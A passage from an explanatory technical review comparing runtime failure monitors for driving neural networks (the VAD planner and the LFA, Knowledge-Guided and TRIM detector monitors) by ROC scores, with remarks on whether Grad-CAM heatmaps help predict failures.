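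The second network, VAD, plans the car's path for the next three seconds. A failure was a path that differed from the human driver's by more than two metres on average. Internal features scored 0.868, against 0.924 for the planned path combined with the car's current motion and the driving command, such as "turn left". Under a slightly broader definition of failure that included collisions, internal features scored 0.844, while the path and command scored 0.815 without the car's motion and 0.900 with it.

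The VAD comparison is also partly circular, since the planned path helps determine whether a case is a failure. Advani and colleagues therefore tested the monitors on failures that depend on surroundings the simpler monitor had no information about. The simpler monitor still scored higher for contact with the edge of the road, at 0.818 to 0.780. For passing within a metre of another road user, the two were nearly equal, at 0.703 and 0.705.

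This is only indirect evidence about heatmaps, because the monitors used classifiers trained on labelled failures, and their inputs were internal features without the gradients that link a Grad-CAM map to a particular output. But the same kind of test can be applied to a heatmap score. Chapagai and colleagues ran it on chest X-rays and found practically no benefit. The skin-lesion study did not run it.

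The phase of the task can distort such a test. Advani and colleagues also tried to predict when VAD's path would point more than 10 degrees away from the human driver's. The driving command alone scored 0.795, because these errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads. On sharply curved paths, every monitor was close to chance. A heatmap score could look useful just because the maps differ between straight roads and bends, so the engineer should compare monitors within each phase as well as overall.

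### Object detectors in cars

When a detector misses a pedestrian, it produces no box, so Grad-CAM has no box score to use as its target. Recent monitors for this problem work directly from the feature maps, but most discard the positions that a heatmap would show.

*LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) averages each feature map to a single number and trains a small transformer to predict whether the detector has missed anything. The transformer's attention weights show which layers matter, but not which parts of the image. The table compares *LFA* with monitors that use only the detector's confidence or only its last layer of features, again by the area under the ROC curve. KITTI and BDD100K are collections of road images.

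| Detector and images | Confidence | Last layer | Several layers (LFA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, KITTI | 0.854 | 0.891 | 0.912 |
| Faster R-CNN, KITTI | 0.735 | 0.793 | 0.842 |
| DETR, BDD100K | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.805 |
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | 0.701 | 0.697 | 0.716 |

On the larger and more varied BDD100K collection, confidence alone beat the last layer, and using several layers added less than 0.02.

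*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) keeps more of the spatial layout. Its monitor compares YOLOv8's feature maps with a description of the image from DINO, a general-purpose vision model, and rejects the image if the two do not match. At a setting meant to reject 5% of the safe images, YOLOv8 found 84.5% of the people in the images the monitor accepted, compared with 64.3% in all the test images. These were everyday photographs rather than footage from cars. On unfamiliar kinds of image, such as paintings and sketches, YOLOv8 found an average of only 34.2% of the people in accepted images, close to the 32.8% for a simpler method based on distance to the training features.

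*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) monitors a detector over time. The detector uses LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. Storing and processing full feature maps for several frames would take too much memory and computation, so TRIM keeps five statistics for each map, including its average and maximum. Using four frames instead of one raised the area under the ROC curve from 0.686 to 0.704. The part of the monitor that processes the sequence takes 0.159 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

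The detector's confidence did worse than chance here, scoring 0.436. Yatbaz and colleagues think this is because crowded scenes contain more objects to miss and also more that the detector recognises with high confidence. However, their confidence monitor used only the highest confidence in each frame, so a better summary of the outputs, such as one that includes the number of detected objects, might have done well.

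TRIM is still far from usable as an alarm on its own. To catch 95% of the frames with a missed object, it must also flag 75.9% of the frames without one. Since about 15% of the test frames had a missed object, fewer than one alarm in five would be correct.
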